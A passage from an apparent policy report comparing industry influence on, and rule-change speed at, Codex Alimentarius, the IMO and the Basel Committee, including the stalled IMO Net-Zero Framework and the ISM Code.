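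JECFA depends heavily on data from the companies whose products it assesses. It stated in 2010 that most of the evaluations in its residue reports rest on unpublished proprietary data. In the 2004 report on ractopamine residues, 34 of the 43 references are marked as submitted by the sponsor, Elanco, then a division of the drug company Eli Lilly. The volunteer study used to set the acceptable daily intake was also an unpublished Elanco report. JECFA summarizes such studies in some detail, but the data still belong to the company. In its reports, JECFA warns national authorities not to approve a drug based on an evaluation without the data owner's permission.

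JECFA relies on drug companies' studies partly because the companies need them anyway to get their drugs approved at home, and few others would pay for them. Data from other sources is not necessarily better. JECFA found three Chinese studies usable, but the laboratories had not validated an important step in their analysis, and a fourth study arrived late and without its authors' names.

The scientific assessments are also short of money. In 2012 the United States and the EU, which disagreed over ractopamine, wrote a joint paper asking for more funding for the expert committees. They raised the possibility that some of it could come from outside government, and the Commission set up a sub-committee to consider how. Members recognized that accepting such money would have to comply with FAO and WHO rules meant to protect the experts' independence.

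## What access industry has and what it gains

Companies supply most of the studies behind Codex residue limits and take part in the meetings where governments settle the text of standards. Each government chooses its own Codex delegation and may include company employees, while trade associations attend separately as observers. The IMO also allows industry to attend as delegates or observers, and some states have let the private firm that runs their ship registry help represent them. Banks have no seat on the Basel Committee, but they answer its public consultations, supply the data for its impact studies and lobby the supervisors who sit on it.

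### Company staff at Codex

The best-known early count of industry participants appeared in *Cracking the Codex*, a report for a British campaign coalition. The report covered every Codex committee that met between 1989 and 1991 and found 660 people from industry, 26% of all participants, according to *Diet for a Corporate Planet* (Avery, 1993). Of the non-government members of national delegations, 81% came from industry and 1% from public interest groups. Nestlé had 30 experts on national delegations, while only 22 of the 105 participating countries sent more than 30 people.

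Later researchers used the participant lists attached to meeting reports. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022) covers eleven sessions of the nutrition committee. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) covers a shorter period of the same committee's meetings, and *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (2024), by the same group, covers the labelling committee. The results differ partly because some counts include everyone present and others include only national delegates.

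| Count | Committee and years | People counted | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | All committees, 1989–91 | All participants | 26% |
| Avery | Nutrition, 1989–91 | All participants | 47% |
| Silva and colleagues | Nutrition, 2009–19 | All participants | 42% |
| Boatwright and colleagues (2021) | Nutrition, 2015–19 | National delegates | 28.5% |
| Boatwright and colleagues (2024) | Labelling, 2016–23 | National delegates | 16.1% |

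Industry's share of participants in the nutrition committee has fallen only slightly in three decades, and 40 of the committee's 67 observer organizations were business associations. Civil society groups still supply about 1% of national delegates in both committees.

Figures for single countries need more care because Silva and colleagues average only the years in which a country brought someone from industry. They give Canada an average private-sector share of 36.7%, but Canada brought people from industry in only two of the eleven years, and its average over all eleven is under 7%.

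Each delegation has one vote regardless of its size, so thirty Nestlé experts do not have thirty votes. But they can help write a country's position, and sometimes nobody else is there to do it. In at least four delegations to the nutrition committee, the only delegate came from the food industry. Costa Rica, Malaysia and Mozambique have each been represented only by industry at the labelling committee.

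Some delegates also change affiliation. One member of the Russian delegation represented a business federation in 2016 and the government from 2017. A Brazilian delegate came from the University of São Paulo in 2010, attended with the International Life Sciences Institute from 2012 to 2014, and then returned as a university delegate. The institute is a research body founded by a former Coca-Cola executive.

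### Shipping companies and registries at the IMO

InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) reports that 31% of countries at a meeting of the IMO's environment committee were represented "in part" by business interests. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, based its analysis on delegate lists, written submissions and outcomes. One employee in a delegation of twenty would put a country in the 31%, so the figure measures how common the practice is but is weak evidence of how much companies influenced each country's position.

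*Influence and transparency at the IMO*, by Psaraftis and Kontovas, looks more closely at the committee's April 2018 meeting, which adopted the IMO's first climate strategy. Japan sent 45 people, seven of them from its shipowners' association. Four of the ten Greek delegates came from the Union of Greek Shipowners, and four of the 24 Danish delegates came from the shipping company Maersk. Brazil's delegation included five people from the mining company Vale. Shipowners' associations sent another 47 people as observers. DNV GL, a classification society (a private firm that inspects ships), had four people in Germany's delegation, four in Norway's and two in the delegation of the classification societies' association.

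Environmental groups also use the loose rules. The Clean Shipping Coalition brought 29 people under its name, more than any other observer that Psaraftis and Kontovas list. None worked for the coalition itself, and one was from InfluenceMap.

International Registries, a private company based in the United States, runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry. InfluenceMap reported that the company partly represented the country at the IMO and that its payments made up about 10% of the government's annual non-aid revenue. This looks like a serious conflict of interest, particularly because the country's tonnage gives it influence at the IMO. But in 2021 the Marshall Islands, much of which lies barely above sea level, joined the Solomon Islands in proposing a levy of $100 a tonne on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. A registry would be unlikely to want that levy for its customers, so the government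 can evidently set its own policy on issues that matter enough to it.

InfluenceMap concluded that the industry had captured the IMO's climate policy, and that three shipping associations had lobbied to delay any rules until 2023. Kitack Lim, then the IMO's Secretary-General, rejected the report, according to Marine Link's *IMO Contests ‘Corporate Capture’ Report* (2017). Psaraftis and Kontovas accept that companies have extensive access but call InfluenceMap's scoring simplistic. An association lost points for opposing tighter design standards for ships, even if it objected because they might make ships less safe. Psaraftis and Kontovas found no evidence of a coordinated effort to delay rules, and suggest that influence is too fragmented for one. They rely heavily on their own experience of IMO meetings, which helps them interpret a delegate list but also makes them insiders.

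Industry's position has since shifted. The International Chamber of Shipping, which InfluenceMap had accused of leading the opposition to climate action, supported the emissions rules that governments voted in October 2025 to postpone.

Written submissions may be a better guide to influence than headcounts, because a delegation that proposes nothing can only react to other people's drafts. Since 2010 the classification societies' association has submitted more papers to the IMO than any government except the United States, Japan and Germany. Greece, whose owners control the world's largest fleet, ranked 18th. But one well-chosen intervention can evidently achieve more than many papers, as when Greece persuaded the IMO in 2004 to reverse a decision that would have required double hulls on bulk carriers.

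### What industry won and lost at Codex

One way to test whether access gave companies influence is to compare what they asked for with what a committee adopted. Boatwright and colleagues (2021) did this for the revision of the standard on follow-up formula, a milk product for babies over six months and young children, following three disputes up to the end of 2019.

The longest dispute was about labels. Manufacturers often put a 1 on infant formula, a 2 on follow-up formula and a 3 on milk for toddlers, in similar packaging, so that advertising one product also promotes the others. WHO calls this cross-promotion and wants it to end, because companies can use it to get around bans on advertising infant formula. The nutrition committee drafted a ban that used the term. The United States objected that Codex had no definition of cross-promotion and that the word could create barriers to trade,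 and the formula makers' association also opposed the ban. After the labelling committee agreed that the term was unclear, Australia proposed other wording. The final draft dropped the term, but industry got only part of what it wanted, because products aimed at older infants still could not carry images, text or numbers that promoted the other products.

The formula makers wanted a minimum of 1.65 grams of protein per 100 kilocalories, but the committee chose 1.8. They also wanted products with less protein to need only "scientific substantiation", but the committee required clinical evaluation. Dairy producers, who sell the protein, had different interests, so industry did not win or lose this dispute as a single group. Countries with large dairy industries generally wanted the higher minimum and got it, but the dairy association failed to get a higher maximum for older infants.

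The third dispute went mostly against the companies. For children aged one to three, the committee prohibited added sucrose and fructose and set a low limit on other carbohydrates except lactose, the sugar in milk. The formula makers' association and several exporting countries had opposed restrictions on sweet ingredients.

Industry had many people at the meetings, but its record was mixed. A country's position also did not always match the make-up of its delegation. Kenya spoke against cross-promotion in 2017 although its delegation included industry people, and Burkina Faso and Mali gave up the term in 2019 although only officials represented them. Boatwright and colleagues (2021) say that they do not establish causality. They had no minutes of the meetings and could not follow conversations in the corridors, where delegates may have settled a good deal.

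Codex's guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels gave industry a vaguer text than health groups sought. These groups wanted Codex to endorse warnings such as "high in sugar", which food companies called alarmist. According to Boatwright and colleagues (2024), the committee did not settle whether the guidelines cover warnings. Both sides could welcome the exclusion of infant and follow-up formula, because formula makers thought front-of-pack labels would discriminate against their products and the campaign group IBFAN feared that a favourable label would help to sell them. The vagueness has not stopped governments from acting. By mid-2025 at least 40 countries had some kind of front-of-pack label, according to *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling* (Shats, Berasi and colleagues, 2025), although food companies have fought many of them with legal and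 trade threats.

### Expertise as a reason for access

Companies defend their presence at Codex mainly by saying that they have knowledge governments need. A pesticide makers' representative told Avery that regulators who relied on industry's data had to be able to talk to industry. A US delegate to the committee on veterinary drugs said that the scientists on American delegations were there for their expertise and "just happen to be from industry". Industry groups also ask for better public science. Arnold reports in *Codex Alimentarius Commission (CAC) 47 draws to a close* that a coalition of farmers and traders has called for more experts and steadier funding at Codex.

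The need for data does not explain why a company's employee should sit on a country's delegation, because a company can send its studies to the expert committees and answer questions as an observer. Data can also come from sources with undisclosed interests. Supporters of less protein and more carbohydrate in follow-up formula cited an expert report funded by Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other formula makers. Boatwright and colleagues (2021) found that the report's disclosure statement declared no conflicts of interest.

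The rule that observers cannot vote is a limited safeguard, because Codex usually decides by consensus. Delegates spend most of their time on wording, and observers may comment on drafts and join the working groups that prepare them (Russ, Baker and colleagues, 2021, *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You*). Attending year after year also costs money. *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling*, an interview-based study, attributes industry's advantage at Codex to relationships, knowledge and resources, which the cost of taking part reinforces.

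### Banks and the Basel Committee

Banks influence the Basel Committee largely through the data they supply. In a quantitative impact study (QIS), banks calculate how much capital they would need under a draft rule, and supervisors compare the results with what the banks need now. The Committee can hardly set a sensible requirement without such a study, which depends on data the banks hold.

*From Failure to Failure* (Lall 2012) argues that large international banks captured Basel II. Through personal contacts with Committee members, they learned early what was under discussion, and they shaped the main choices before smaller banks and developing countries became involved. Their main gain was permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own credit ratings of borrowers. *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (Young 2012), which examines lobbying over the same accord, concludes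 instead that banks had plenty of access but the Committee often rejected their requests.

Banks got some of what they wanted in Basel II. They wanted the Basel Committee to accept models of their whole loan portfolio, which would have given them credit for spreading their risks, but it refused. They also disliked a new charge for operational risk, meaning losses from such things as fraud and failed computer systems. The Committee kept the charge but cut its intended size from about 20% of minimum capital to 12%. In 2003 it also accepted the banks' argument that capital should cover only unexpected losses, since they already set money aside for expected ones.

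Lall and Young disagree partly because they measure different things. A lobby that loses nine requests out of ten has mostly failed by Young's measure, but if the tenth was the use of internal ratings, it may have got most of what it wanted. The capture argument faces a harder problem, because many supervisors already believed in internal models. They had accepted them for market risk in 1996, and the crude weights of Basel I had obvious faults. When regulators and banks want the same thing, readers cannot tell from the final text who persuaded whom. The banks' head start is Lall's best evidence, because it would have mattered even if nobody changed their mind.

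Data from banks can also work against them. In 2004 and 2005, large American banks estimated that Basel II would reduce their total minimum capital by 15.5%. This alarmed American regulators, who delayed the new rules and limited how far capital could fall.

A trade association can avoid some of this risk by running an impact study itself and deciding how to present it. ISDA, the derivatives industry's association, is a current example. *Isda's Basel III playbook* (Becker, 2026) profiled its chief executive, Scott O'Malia, under a headline based on Theodore Roosevelt's advice to speak softly and carry a big stick, with "a big QIS" (quantitative impact study) in place of the stick.

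The result of such a study depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of banks holds 100 billion in capital against trading losses, and that a draft rule would let them keep using their own models only if the models pass a new test. The requirement rises to 110 billion if every model passes and to 160 billion if none does. An association could truthfully warn of a 60% increase, and outsiders could not easily check it because the positions behind the figure are confidential. Supervisors can demand the underlying data, but politicians and journalists usually have only the headline number.

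Official studies can weaken such warnings. In 2010 the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, forecast that the planned reforms would reduce output in the United States, the euro area and Japan by about 3% over five years. Economists from central banks and regulators estimated a much smaller loss, and the Committee adopted the reforms, though it phased them in over several years. Banks that fail to change a standard in Basel can still oppose it at home, as American banks did when they campaigned against the 2023 capital proposal.

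### Disclosure, delegates and the press

Neither Codex nor the IMO limits whom a government may include in its delegation. Transparency International's *Governance at the International Maritime Organisation* (2018) objected that company employees in IMO delegations faced no conflict-of-interest rules or code of conduct, even when they determined their government's position. WHO is stricter about delegations to its own assembly. Its constitution favours delegates from health ministries with technical qualifications, and a committee reviews their credentials, according to Russ and colleagues. Formula makers who could not easily join a delegation to WHO can therefore join one to Codex, which WHO helps to run.

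Codex and the IMO record who attends, but the accuracy of the lists depends on what delegates enter. In 2019, eleven Vietnamese delegates to the Codex nutrition committee were listed without an organization. Boatwright and colleagues (2021) searched for them online and identified five as industry personnel, bringing the industry total to 12 of the delegation's 21 members. At the IMO, an employee of Lloyd's Register, a classification society, was listed in 2018 as an environmental manager of a professional institute. A shipping company's employee can likewise attend for Greece under the name of the national chamber of shipping. Psaraftis and Kontovas found no rule against switching delegations between meetings.

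Codex publishes its meeting papers and the written comments of members and observers, which lets researchers trace proposals. The electronic working groups that do much of the drafting are closed to public view. Countries that export formula often help to lead these groups. For example, New Zealand and France provided two of the three co-chairs of the follow-up formula review. At the IMO, Transparency International found detailed records of committee meetings but very little about the Council, and no policy on public access to information.

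The Basel Committee meets in private, but it publishes the letters it receives in consultations unless the sender asks for confidentiality. Anyone can compare the demands in a bank's published letter with the final standard, but there is no similar public record of what the bank tells its national supervisor informally.

According to Psaraftis and Kontovas's summary of Transparency International's findings, journalists in 2018 could not report freely on IMO meetings, and non-profit groups with consultative status risked expulsion if they criticized the organization or reported what countries had said. Such restrictions hurt campaigners more than companies, because publicity is often a campaign group's main way to pressure a government, whereas a shipping company can ask for a place in its delegation.

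Governments can disclose more about their delegations without waiting for any of these bodies to change its rules. Under guidelines from 1979, the United States publishes a list of its delegations that include private-sector members. One such list, the US Department of State's *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1994), covers meetings from June 1992 to December 1993 and came out in April 1994, up to 22 months after the meetings took place.

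## How fast each body can change its rules

A new rule is delayed first while governments agree on a text, and again before the text takes effect. The three bodies differ in which of these stages takes longer.

### Eight steps at Codex

Work on a Codex standard begins when the Commission approves a written proposal for it (step 1). The secretariat arranges a first draft (step 2) and sends it to governments and observers for comment (step 3), and a specialist committee revises it (step 4). The Commission then reviews the revised draft (step 5). If it is satisfied, governments and observers comment again (step 6), the committee discusses the draft again (step 7) and the Commission adopts it as a standard (step 8).

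The Codex Commission meets about once a year and its labelling committee about every eighteen months, so two rounds take roughly three years even if nobody objects. A proposal's schedule should normally run no longer than five years. Nothing happens automatically when a draft overruns, so the limits for bovine somatotropin could reach step 8 in 1995 and stay there.

The precautionary allergen labelling guidelines took seven years. The Commission approved the work in July 2019 and agreed to adopt the text on 7 July 2026. Part of the delay was scientific, because someone had to work out how businesses should assess the risk that remains after good allergen management. The guidelines allow a "may contain" label only where a risk assessment shows such a risk. FAO's *Global food safety standards body Codex agrees on new guidance* reports that seven joint FAO and WHO expert consultations contributed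 to the text. The pandemic also disrupted the committee's meetings.

If a Codex committee thinks its draft is ready after one round, it can recommend that the Commission skip steps 6 and 7 and adopt the text immediately. If members vote, this takes two-thirds of the votes cast. The guidelines on food hygiene in traditional markets followed this shorter process. Work began in late 2022, when the pandemic had made many governments nervous about markets that sell live animals alongside fresh food, and the Commission adopted the guidelines in November 2024. The subject probably helped as much as the procedure, since advice on hygiene in local markets threatens no country's exports. In the zilpaterol dispute, opponents refused the same shortcut and won a year's delay.

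### Tacit acceptance at the IMO

At the IMO, a government proposes a change, a committee agrees to work on it, and a sub-committee of specialists usually drafts it. The committee then approves the draft, and the secretariat circulates it for at least six months before the parties to the treaty vote on adoption. Governments still have to accept the change after it is adopted.

Acceptance used to be the worst delay at the IMO. Under the early conventions, an amendment took effect only after a fixed share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 SOLAS convention between 1966 and 1973, and according to the IMO, none received enough acceptances. Most governments had probably just not completed the paperwork. The IMO put all the amendments into a new convention, the SOLAS of 1974, which took effect in 1980, fourteen years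 after the first amendments were adopted.

The 1974 convention made silence count as consent. Its amendment article, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, works as follows for most of the technical rules:

1. The parties adopt an amendment and a period for objections begins. It lasts two years unless they choose a different period, which must be at least one year.
2. The amendment fails if more than one-third of the parties, or parties with at least half of world tonnage, object within that period.
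3. Otherwise it counts as accepted on the last day of the period and enters into force six months later, for every party that has not objected.

Under SOLAS, an amendment can enter into force no sooner than eighteen months after it is adopted. Under MARPOL the minimum is sixteen, because the objection period can be as short as ten months. MARPOL also requires slightly fewer objections to block an amendment, one-third of the parties instead of more than one-third. MARPOL's annex on air pollution has 108 parties, so 36 objections would block an amendment to it, but 37 would be needed under the SOLAS wording.

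For shipowners the fixed date may matter more than the speed, because they can order equipment knowing when inspectors will start to ask for it. But a rule can enter into force well before it has much effect at sea. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, SOLAS changes to a ship's structure apply only to ships built after the amendment enters into force, counting from the start of construction, and ships often sail for decades. A government can also give notice that it will not apply an amendment for up to a year. Changes to the SOLAS articles or its chapter of general provisions still need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

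### The four-year cycle

The IMO has deliberately given up some of this speed. Its *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) revived a lapsed practice of letting amendments take effect only every four years. The dates are 1 January 2020, 2024, 2028 and so on. An amendment adopted less than eighteen months before one of these dates should wait for the next.

In June 2025, for example, governments adopted new rules on pilot transfer. A pilot is a local navigator who guides a ship in or out of port, and usually boards by climbing a ladder up its side while it is moving. A sub-committee had drawn up the rules in June 2024, according to IMO's *Required pilot transfer arrangements for pilots and other personnel* (2025). They could have taken effect around the end of 2026, but the cycle delayed them until 1 January 2028. The safety committee seems to have considered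 this a long wait, since IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation V/23* (2025) deals with applying the rules before then.

Missing a deadline can delay a change by years. At its May 2026 session, the safety committee adopted SOLAS amendments on a new radio system for exchanging data, in time to take effect in 2028. It also approved, but did not yet adopt, changes to the financing of the system that tracks ships at long range. These changes cannot take effect before 1 January 2032, according to Bureau Veritas' *Maritime Safety Committee 111th Session (MSC 111) Summary Report*.

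The guidance lets governments depart from the cycle when another body's rules change, or after a serious accident or near miss if similar ones are likely to affect much of the world's fleet and the existing rules cannot prevent them. In practice, governments are more flexible than the guidance suggests. For instance, IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* records that the duty to report containers lost overboard took effect under SOLAS on that date.

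The IMO can bring a binding rule into force in under three years, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its assembly ordered a review of ship security that November. A special conference adopted SOLAS amendments and a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and they entered into force on 1 July 2004, within three weeks of the earliest date legally possible. A voluntary text can take effect sooner. The IMO adopted a non-mandatory code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July.

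### Long phase-ins at Basel

The Basel Committee publishes a draft, takes comments, studies the likely effect on banks' capital and often consults a second time. Its members then agree on a final text, which the governors and heads of supervision endorse. No treaty procedure follows, so the Committee could in principle ask for a standard to apply within months, but it usually allows years.

The final Basel III reforms began with a consultation on operational risk in October 2014. Drafts on credit risk and on a floor for internal models followed that December, and the Committee consulted again on much of the package in 2015 and 2016. The governors and heads of supervision endorsed the final package in December 2017, to start in January 2022. The output floor was to begin at 50% and rise to 72.5% by January 2027.

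Then came Covid. On 27 March 2020, sixteen days after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, the governors and heads of supervision put every date back by a year. The reforms had taken more than three years to agree, and postponing them took about two weeks. (Many members missed the new date as well.)

A bank that needs a higher capital ratio can keep its profits, sell new shares or cut its lending. The Committee allows long phase-ins because a bank that has to raise its ratio quickly is more likely to cut lending. But long phase-ins also leave banks for years with less capital than supervisors have already decided they need.

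The Basel Committee's quickest major reform also took years to come fully into force. The Committee published the main proposals for the first Basel III package in December 2009, when the financial crisis was still recent, and the final text a year later. The requirements then took effect in stages from 2013 to 2019.

| | Allergen labels (Codex) | Pilot transfer (SOLAS) | Final Basel III reforms |
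|---|---|---|---|
| **Early step** | Commission approves the work, July 2019 | Sub-committee draws up the rules, June 2024 | First consultation, October 2014 |
| **Adoption** | July 2026 | June 2025 | December 2017 |
| **Effective date** | None; each country decides | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2023; full output floor on 1 January 2028 |
| **Early step to adoption** | 7 years | 1 year | 3 years 2 months |
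| **Adoption to effective date** | No fixed period | 2 years 6 months | 5 years; 10 for the full floor |

The pilot rules took longer to make than the table shows, because the count starts only after the specialists had a text. The SOLAS date is the only one in the table that binds governments.

### The Net-Zero Framework

None of these procedures speeds up a rule change much when powerful governments oppose it. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships, is the clearest recent case.

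In 2023 the IMO's members agreed unanimously to aim for net-zero emissions from shipping by about 2050. The framework was meant to achieve this through amendments to MARPOL's air pollution annex. It would have applied to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of the sector's emissions. Each ship would have had to lower its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy, counting those from producing the fuel as well as using it. There were two tiers of targets, and a ship that missed even the easier one would have paid a proposed $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The payments would have gone into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries.

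The environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions and the United States absent. Adoption would take two-thirds of the annex's parties present and voting, and according to IMO, abstentions do not count. The framework had received 63 of the 79 votes cast, or 80%, so it seemed to have more support than it needed.

The United States campaigned against the IMO's net-zero framework all summer. On 10 October, days before the session that was to adopt it, the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation publicly threatened supporting governments with port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews, exclusion of ships from American ports and sanctions on officials. The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the net zero framework* describes growing reports of bullying during the session.

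Opponents also challenged the procedure. The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed adopting the framework under explicit acceptance, the old method that had failed in the 1960s and that MARPOL still allows, as reported in Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Many governments supported the idea. The drafting group included both acceptance procedures in its text, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

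The choice would have made an enormous difference:

| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **A government that does nothing** | Counts as accepting | Counts as not accepting |
| **Number of parties that decides it** | 36 of 108 can stop the amendment by objecting | 72 of 108 must accept |
| **Tonnage that decides it** | Objectors with 50% can stop it | Accepting parties must have 50% |
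| **Entry into force** | 16 months after adoption at the earliest | Whenever enough parties have accepted, if ever |

Under explicit acceptance, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands could have come close to blocking the framework by doing nothing, because they have so much tonnage. The draft's fixed dates also assumed tacit acceptance. BIMCO, an association of shipowners, warned in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that some requirements might have become retroactive if acceptances came in late.

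Governments were close to voting on the switch when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, which had backed the framework in April, voted for the delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had also backed it then, abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework*.

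Adoption would probably have failed, though a vote to delay is not the same as a vote against. If the 49 had all voted yes and the 57 had all voted no, the framework would have had 46% of the vote. Supporters also worried that a narrow win might not last, because states with half the world's tonnage could still have objected afterwards, and large registries were among the doubters.

Tacit acceptance may have made fights over adoption harder. When an amendment needed dozens of formal acceptances, a government that disliked it could let it be adopted and then not accept it. Now a government that does nothing is bound, so an opponent has to defeat the amendment in the adoption vote or persuade many other governments to object afterwards. Most SOLAS and MARPOL amendments are routine and no government tries to block them, but the Net-Zero Framework would have moved large sums of money and raised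 the cost of the fuel that nearly every ship burns.

### The second postponement

The year's delay did not produce agreement. After the environment committee's session in spring 2026, the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, declared the talks "back on track" (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus*, 2026), and the committee reserved 4 December for resuming the adjourned session. At a later working group, BIMCO (2026) noticed that many delegations avoided referring explicitly to the 2023 strategy. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that by late November several were arguing that mandatory payments did not belong in the air pollution annex. The IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that the parties could put them there.

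The committee met from 30 November to 4 December 2026. On the first morning it decided to use the Friday reserved for the adjourned session for its own meeting, so there could be no vote on adoption. Most countries still supported the framework's basic design (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026), and China was again among the supporters. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers led the opposition. The chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission reportedly threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of states that backed the plan (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027*, 2026).

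The session ended with a three-page outline, which Dominguez described as "not agreed text". It is weaker than the framework in some respects and vaguer in others. There would at first be one tier of targets instead of two, splitting into two at an unspecified date, and governments would renegotiate the targets for 2028 to 2035. Companies that missed a target could invest in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that a company might then earn a return on an investment it made because it broke the rules. Tonga complained that the outline only postponed the main arguments until the next session.

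Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote. He argued that governments would have to cooperate for years on guidelines and fuel certification, and that a split would make this harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, since the IMO relies on flag states to enforce whatever it adopts. But seeking consensus also gives a determined minority a reason to hold out, and the outline already contains one of that minority's proposals.

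IMO governments will discuss a new legal text in April 2027 and could resume the adjourned session that October. If they adopted the text then, tacit acceptance could bring it into force sixteen months later, in February 2029. That interval is the same as in the first draft, but by October 2027 the negotiations since the 2023 strategy would have taken more than four years.

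## From detailed ship rules to safety management and goal-based standards

Most of the older SOLAS rules are prescriptive, meaning they state exactly what a shipyard must build or what equipment a ship must carry. An inspector can check these rules by simple measurement, but they cover only the dangers their drafters foresaw and have little to do with how people run the ship. Since 1998 the IMO has also required shipping companies to manage safety through documented and audited procedures. It has begun to write goal-based standards, which state a result and require proof that the chosen design achieves it.

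### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The disaster killed 193 people, according to MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain could not see them from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise.

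Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, examined the company's head office as well as the crew. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had dismissed the idea. Sheen called the management failures "the disease of sloppiness", a phrase that IMO's *Safety management and safety culture* quotes.

The IMO soon required an indicator light, which is easy to prescribe, but that rule does not stop a company's office from ignoring the next fault its captains report. In 1987 the IMO's assembly asked for guidelines on how companies should manage passenger ferries, on board and ashore, and in 1989 and 1991 it adopted guidelines for ships in general. These developed into the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which the IMO adopted in 1993 and made mandatory in 1998.

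### What a company must have

The ISM Code puts its duties on the "company", which IMO defines as the ship's owner, or a manager or charterer that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. The company must have a safety management system, with procedures for the main work on board, emergencies and maintenance. It must assess the risks to its ships, analyse accidents and near misses, and audit itself. It must also name a "designated person" ashore with direct access to top management, so that a captain has someone else to contact if a complaint is not resolved.

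The company writes its own procedures. A ferry operator might require an officer to watch the bow doors close and report to the bridge, while a tanker operator would write more about cleaning tanks.

The flag state, or more often a classification society acting for it, audits the company and its ships. A company that passes receives a Document of Compliance, and each of its ships receives a Safety Management Certificate once the auditor has verified that people in the office and on board follow the approved system, as MPA Singapore's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* explains. Auditors return to the company every year and to each ship about every two and a half years.

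Under IMO's *Verifying compliance with the ISM code*, auditors should determine whether a company's safety management system conforms to the Code and whether it ensures that the company meets the Code's safety objectives. Conformity is much easier to check. For example, an auditor can read the schedule of fire drills, but has to watch a drill to learn whether the crew can fight a fire.

### Goals for hulls

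Classification societies have long written the detailed rules for ships' structure, such as how thick the steel must be. The IMO had no direct oversight of these rules until it introduced goal-based standards, as its then Secretary-General, Kitack Lim, acknowledged in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Endorses Common Structural Rules*. The IMO adopted the standards for oil tankers and bulk carriers in 2010. They apply to ships at least 150 metres long with building contracts signed on or after 1 July 2016, according to IMO's *Goal-based standards*.

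The standards have five tiers:

| Tier | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Goals** | What the ship must achieve | Safe and environmentally friendly throughout its design life, if properly operated and maintained |
| **2. Functional requirements** | What the design must provide for | A design life of at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions |
| **3. Verification** | How auditors check the rules in tier 4 | Comparison of a society's rules with tiers 1 and 2 |
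| **4. Detailed rules** | What the shipyard must build | Minimum thickness of hull plates |
| **5. Industry practice** | How the shipyard does the work | Welding and quality-control procedures |

Shipyards therefore still follow prescriptive rules. The IMO has left the detail to bodies that employ structural engineers and can revise their rules without amending a treaty, and it checks those rules.

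The Secretary-General forms the audit teams from experts nominated by governments. The teams compare a society's rules with the functional requirements and report each failure as a non-conformity, and the Maritime Safety Committee then decides whether the rules comply. IMO reported that in 2016, after the first audits, the committee confirmed that the rules of 12 societies complied. Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia (BKI) was audited later, and its first audit found ten non-conformities. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, the committee agreed in May 2026 that BKI had corrected all ten.

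One delegation objected that BKI still seemed to be basing its rules on a newer version of the wave data without having documented the consequences. This mattered because a designer who assumes milder seas can use thinner steel, so ships could become weaker even though the stated safety goal stayed the same. The committee accepted the correction anyway, but asked the auditors to explain their conclusion. It also confirmed that 14 societies still met the standards, although BKI had a new non-conformity to fix.

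### Putting a price on a safety rule

The IMO has a method for judging whether a proposed rule is worth its cost, called Formal Safety Assessment. It has five steps:

1. Analysts list what can go wrong and rank the hazards.
2. They estimate how often each accident happens and how many people it kills.
3. They devise measures that would reduce the largest risks.
4. They compare the cost of each measure with its benefits.
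5. They recommend measures to the IMO committee, which makes the decision.

The cost test in step 4 divides a measure's net cost by the number of deaths it should prevent:

net cost per fatality averted = (cost − economic benefit) ÷ fatalities averted.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better fire-detection system costs $200,000 over a ship's life and saves $50,000 in fire damage. If it prevents one death for every ten ships that carry it, or 0.1 deaths per ship, the result is

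(200,000 − 50,000) ÷ 0.1 = $1.5 million.

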